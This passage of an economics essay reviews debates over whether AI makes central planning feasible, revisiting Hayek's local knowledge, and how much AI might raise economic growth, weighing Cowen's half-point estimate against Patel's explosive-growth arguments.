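Some of Hayek's examples of local knowledge are out of date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that a retailer can now use software and detailed sales data to find half-empty lorries and surplus stock better than a shopkeeper can. They have good evidence that information technology can move such decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

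The wider figures also fit this account. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017.

But nearly all of this happened before modern AI, and chains may also have grown because they could buy more cheaply or borrow more easily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do, and that local decisions may work better in times of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. The second point is a large concession to Hayek, who thought economic problems arise only because things change.

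The economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, the local routines are often already in a manual, while the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. With AI, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock in ways that used to require a large company. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread widely. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

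In terms of the model, Goldfarb's argument is that AI raises α as well as K. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the chain of 100 cafés, the threshold for λ rises from about 1.2 to 1.8, even when headquarters can keep track of every café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility, but think centralisation will still prevail where cafés gain a lot from coordination. Neither side has measured λ or α in a real firm, so the disagreement is hard to settle for now. Goldfarb is also sceptical of drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from the model, and this seems right, since a world of much larger chains would still be a market economy.

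### Products nobody has asked for

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, subtitled "Even superintelligence needs a price", responds to optimists including Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. One of its arguments is about tacit knowledge. A bank manager senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, though she couldn't list the cues. An AI could train on recordings of such meetings, but someone with the manager's kind of judgement would first have to decide what to record.

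This argument is not very convincing on its own. The essay admits that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and that cars now drive themselves. It argues that judging people is different in kind from driving. But a bank could test this by comparing the manager's decisions with an AI's and seeing which loans went bad. The essay cites no such comparison.

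The argument from discovery is stronger. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and the rest of the company objected to making one. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Cosmos Institute argues that better data on what consumers said they wanted would not have helped, because they only wanted a Walkman once it existed.

An AI might have had Morita's idea, and perhaps many others like it, but somebody would still have had to make the product and see whether people bought it. The story supports letting many companies try things and letting customers refuse them. It gives little support to local decision-making, since Morita was at the top of a large company and overruled the people below him. Patel's automated firm also needs this kind of market test, because the central AI can absorb everything its copies have seen and still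 be unable to tell whether a new product will sell.

A planner could also test products, as long as people were free to turn them down. But Cosmos Institute points out that an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses only his own capital, while a society that has dismantled its price system may be unable to restore it. Even someone who thinks AI planning might work therefore has a good reason to start with small experiments.

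### Knowledge and power

Cowen returned to centralisation in July 2026, when he asked Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler why anyone should worry about AI centralising power (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026). He saw an extremely competitive market, because many large American companies were by then using open-source models, often from China, which by some accounts were only nine months behind the best proprietary ones.

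Acemoglu, who in 2023 had feared the dominance of Google and Microsoft, was now undecided. He put the chance that competition will keep the makers of the main models from gaining much power at roughly 30%, and said he was making the number up. But he thought there was something centralising about putting all the data into one model. Cowen replied that this might be true of the knowledge "but not the power", because the gains would go to users, as they had with electricity. He asked why Acemoglu's estimate wasn't 95%. Acemoglu answered that the huge investments in AI companies and the rivalry between America and China make little sense unless people expect the winner to take most of the gains. He would prefer more specialised models trained on high-quality data, and said that the kind of free society he wants needs decentralisation.

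The investments show what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Cowen's distinction is useful, but it leaves out the difference Hayek drew between general and local knowledge. Models learn mostly general knowledge from books and websites, the kind Hayek was willing to leave to a panel of experts. A haulage company knows that one of its lorries is half empty this morning, but an AI provider learns this only if the company connects the model to its records. If thousands of companies did that with the same provider and let it keep the data, the provider would hold far more local knowledge than any planning ministry ever did. If each company ran an open-source model on its own computers instead, that knowledge would stay with the company.

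## How much AI could raise economic growth

Cowen and Patel disagree more openly about growth than about planning. In the 2024 interview, Patel brought up Adam Smith, who worked out how rich an economy could become though his own barely grew, and asked what Smith would expect from billions of AI agents. Cowen thought 10% growth would have been inconceivable to Smith. When Patel asked whether Cowen himself found decades of 10% growth plausible, Cowen said he didn't.

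Cowen added that at such rates growth figures stop meaning much. They work best when people keep buying the same things, such as 10% more apples at roughly the same price. He imagined having $50,000 to spend from either a 1905 Sears catalogue or one from today. Everything in the old catalogue is far cheaper, so it would be the easy choice going by the price index, but people hesitate because they don't want most of what it sells.

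This is a good point about measurement, but it doesn't show that growth will be slow. A cheap cure for a common disease could change millions of lives and add little to GDP. Mowshowitz accepted the point, but suspected that many economists now dismiss 10% growth because they have never seen it, the same reason Cowen gave for Smith. He also doubted that growth would stay at 10% for decades, because he expected it to keep accelerating unless it reached a limit or caused a catastrophe.

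### Is the universe legible?

Cowen doubted that the whole universe is "legible", meaning that there may be no fruitful way to apply more intelligence to some parts of it. For example, physicists have not united general relativity with quantum mechanics, and perhaps there is no final theory for an AI to find. He still expected AI to raise productivity visibly and bring back the pace of change of the earlier twentieth century.

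Patel granted that discoveries may get harder, but thought humanity would still make much more progress if the number of AI researchers grew faster than the difficulty. Cowen had become less sure that researchers' productivity was falling, because their wages had risen. Patel answered that Google can pay an engineer more for a smaller improvement now that billions of people use the product.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 partly test Cowen's claim. Besides the new linear programming algorithm, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many steps it takes to get from one corner of a many-dimensional shape to another. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite OpenAI's solution concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities is already under way.

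More intelligence has helped with mathematical problems where human experts were stuck. But mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check many of their proofs. A theory of quantum gravity might need an experiment that nobody can build. A great discovery may also do little for growth, just as the linear programming algorithm changes little for planners.

Mowshowitz thought quantum gravity was the wrong example. An AI could fail to unify physics and still be very good at designing drugs or running factories, which matter far more for growth.

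### Half a percentage point

Patel opens the 2025 release by asking why AI won't push growth above 20%. Cowen expected AIs to be smart and conscientious, and to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. He said a drug that would have taken 20 years might take 10, but it would still have to go through clinical trials. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) called the half-point estimate "very much a guess".

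After 35 years, an economy that grew by 2.5% a year would be about 19% larger than if it had grown by 2%. If it grew by 20% a year, it would double every 3.8 years and be about 590 times its original size after 35 years.

Cowen said an extra half-point of annual growth would transform the world over 30 or 40 years. If so, most of the transformation would have to be in things GDP doesn't measure, because the extra growth would make the economy only about 19% larger after 35 years, and an economy growing at 2% gains that much in about nine years. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Cowen expects AI to add half as much each year, but for much longer.

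### Cost disease

Cowen's main argument is cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth become more expensive relative to those with fast growth. A string quartet still needs four players, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

Cowen guessed that government consumption is 18% of the American economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. Including nonprofits, he put the total at half the economy. He expected these sectors to use AI badly and thought replacing them would take perhaps 30 years. Many hospitals and universities are public or nonprofit, so the categories overlap and the true share may be smaller.

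Even if half the economy grows slowly, overall growth could be much higher than Cowen expects. If one half grows by 20% a year and the other by 2%, the whole economy initially grows by 11%. With the slow half still growing by 2%, overall growth would be 2.5% only if the fast half grew by 3%.

Cowen supplied another step in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI adoption is being wildly underestimated* (2025). Industries that adopt AI quickly also get cheaper quickly, which shrinks their share of GDP. How far it shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one good can take the place of another. If the fast half's output rises by a factor of *q* relative to the slow half's, spending on it relative to the slow half changes by a factor of

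*q*^((σ − 1)/σ).

When σ is 1, the exponent is zero, so spending stays evenly split and growth stays at about 11%. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1. After ten years, the fast half's output has risen about fivefold relative to the slow half's, so people spend a fifth as much on the fast half as on the slow half. The fast half's share of all spending is then about 16%, and growth is down to about 5%. After twenty years, the share is below 4% and growth is 2.7%.

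So cost disease can bring growth down close to Cowen's figure, but only after a boom. In the second case, the economy after twenty years is about 1.9 times as large as it would have been if everything had grown by 2% a year. With Cowen's half point, it would be 10% larger than that 2% baseline. However, with σ at 0.5, even unlimited output from the fast half could at most double the size of the whole economy.

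There are reasons to think σ is below 1. Now that farming is productive, people spend a small share of their income on food because they can only eat so much. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, argues that people want both shoes and live concerts, so rapid growth in only some products may "eat itself".

Patel discussed another apparent example, computing, in June 2026 with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell of the research organisation Epoch. The number of transistors has grown astronomically while computing's share of spending has fallen. But Patel pointed out that an H100, a chip used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. People had more valuable uses for it because models had become smarter.

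Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 who expects people to get all the yurts, yogurt and horses they want, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. That economist would have missed the goods people had yet to invent. AI could likewise keep creating new products to spend money on, which would weaken the cost disease. Imas said economists don't have data on how demand would respond, so nobody can say whether 0.5 is a good guess for σ.

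### A thousand workers in every barbershop

Patel objected more directly that cost disease works because labour is limited and productive industries bid up the barber's wage. He said AI could give every barbershop and restaurant a thousand times the workers, and asked why any sector would then stay slow.

Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a general problem. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output and extra intelligence is worth less. He said that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce.

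Cowen named law, energy and people as the inputs that would stay scarce. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. If AI made discovery instant, the wait would fall by only a third. New nuclear plants might take ten years or more, and would supply a tiny part of the power that Patel's vision requires. People are also a bottleneck, Cowen said, including those in his Berkeley audience. Once AI visibly changes the world, many people will oppose the change because they raised their children for a different world.

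In his written version he added the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. A basketball team with one poor defender will keep conceding points to whoever that player is guarding. Where people and AIs work together, the people will soon be the weakest performers, so a better AI will make little difference.

Mowshowitz called Cowen's position a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, meaning it treats the demand for intelligence as fixed even though people keep finding new uses for it. He also thought, reasonably, that an energy shortage would imply a lot of growth. If AI needs so much power that a country can't build plants fast enough, companies must already have very profitable uses for it.

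The rules and habits may not last either. In the June 2026 conversation, Trammell called licensing and similar protections for human workers transitional, because more efficient systems tend to outcompete the rest. Patel reversed the O-ring argument, saying that once AIs are faster and more reliable than people, companies will organise production so that no human can slow it down.

Cowen's bottlenecks are a good reason to expect delay, but a weaker reason to expect AI to add only half a percentage point to annual growth indefinitely. A hospital that can't legally use an AI doctor will stay slow however good the AI becomes, but the law could change quickly. Cowen thinks the slow institutions could be replaced in about 30 years, and if they were, growth might well rise.

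### Ideas and population

Patel also appealed to Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who had spoken at the same conference. In Jones's model, living standards rise because people discover ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once. More people means more ideas, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A simple version is

*g* = *cR*/*A*^β,

where *g* is the growth rate of ideas, *R* the number of researchers, *A* the stock of ideas already found and *c* a constant. The larger β is, the faster research gets harder.

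Suppose β is 1 and ideas grow by 2% a year. If the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold and stays there, growth in ideas jumps to 20%. Growth falls to 10% by the time the stock of ideas has doubled. It is back at 2%, and still falling, once the stock is ten times its original size. Keeping growth at 20% requires the number of researchers to grow by 20% a year, or by about 73% a year if β is 3.

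Patel told Cowen that a tenfold rise in population would bring explosive growth in this model, which is right only for a while. His 2024 argument is better because in it the AI population grows faster than research gets harder. AI copies might multiply that fast, though people can't. In a clip from CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on economic growth*, he predicts "20% growth plus" once data centres and robot factories can do real work and build more of themselves.

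Cowen rejected the model as too dependent on one factor. He said that many fields had become less innovative until about four years before the conversation, even though the number of people with real purchasing power had risen greatly. He thought the quality of the best people and institutions was what mattered, and cited Renaissance Florence, which had about 60,000 inhabitants and produced art that people still value. Patel asked what would happen to growth if the world's population doubled. Cowen seems to have answered that there might be no noticeable difference, though the published transcript mixes up the speakers at this point.

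Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth of the people could have today's economy. Cowen said no, because shrinking can destroy an economy even if expanding does not speed it up proportionally. He called this asymmetry strange and compared it to companies that collapse when they shrink too much, but he gave no mechanism for it.

Florence shows that talent and institutions matter, but Jones could accept that. The disappointing results of hiring more researchers aren't much of an objection either, because his model predicts that if ideas get harder to find, a growing number of researchers may be needed just to hold growth steady. Cowen's stronger point is that many copies of an AI are not the same as a functioning research institution, and they may all have to wait to use the same laboratory.

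Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, doesn't expect growth to explode suddenly. He compares the economy to a chain in which the tasks AI can't do are the weak links. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If AI eventually automated almost every weak link, growth might exceed 5%, but this could take decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a much smaller near-term estimate by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, that AI will raise output by just 4% by 2040.

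### China's 10%

Patel's best historical example was China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping came to power. He asked where the bottlenecks were then. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 a head and is still only a middle-income country. Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. During the Industrial Revolution, when there were no earlier examples to copy, growth was typically about 1.5% a year.

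Mowshowitz suggested that growth under AI could also be a form of catching up, because AI would show people much better ways of producing things, which they would then adopt. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* records a similar argument from Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked with Patel on the essay about automated firms. Besiroglu added the examples of Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, and pointed out that growth had already accelerated after the spread of farming and after the Industrial Revolution.

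Cowen's answer explains why China didn't have to invent much. It explains less well why people, regulation and energy, the bottlenecks he expects to limit AI, didn't stop China from building so fast. But China could also move millions of farm workers into factories, and its government could override many objections. Both are harder in a rich democracy, where few farm workers are left to move and homeowners can block a power line.

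### Data centres and market prices

By late 2026 the AI boom had clearly raised investment, but its effect on productivity was hard to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that the surge in data centre building had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the estimated increase in GDP was about 0.6%.

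These figures are changes in the level of GDP over about two years, so they can't be compared directly with Cowen's half point a year. They also measure what people spent on building and buying, while Cowen was forecasting AI's effect on productivity. Furman thinks productivity has begun to benefit from AI, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher estimate from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. The treatment of imports may account for much of the gap between his estimate and Furman's. But even Slok's figure measures how much AI investment added to growth, and doesn't show that AI has made workers more productive.

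In the 2025 release, Cowen proposed his own test, based on market prices. He said real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal", which he took to mean that investors weren't expecting very rapid growth. Expectations of rapid growth should push up real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, while companies want to borrow and build. In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect. If impatience is 1%, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%.

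Real rates have stayed far below that, which is good evidence that investors don't expect Patel's 20% soon. A small rise would be hard to interpret, because the companies building data centres borrow heavily, and this could raise rates even if nobody expected the whole economy to boom. Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) discusses whether these companies' debts could push up interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

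Share prices no longer look so normal. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Cowen challenged people worried about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that such people had told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that the advice had paid off. A few companies could still make high profits while growth stays slow for everyone else.

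### The latest forecasts

Cowen's estimate has barely changed. TBPN Digest's *AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped* (2026) reports that he repeated his half-point estimate in January 2026, again because of the slow half of the economy. In a keynote that New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) described in June, he said that, because of human bottlenecks, AI would raise growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%.

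Patel has become more cautious about timing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He took the labs' effort to train particular skills into their models as a sign that the labs were not yet close to an AI that learns as people do. He and Cowen could therefore both be right about the next few years.

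Moll and Imas fall between Cowen and Patel. They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They accept that economic forces will limit AI's effect, but still expect it to add several times as much to growth as Cowen does. The Bennett School reports Anthropic's growth scenarios as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which means that betting on such a rise is worthwhile only for someone who thinks its chance is above 20%.
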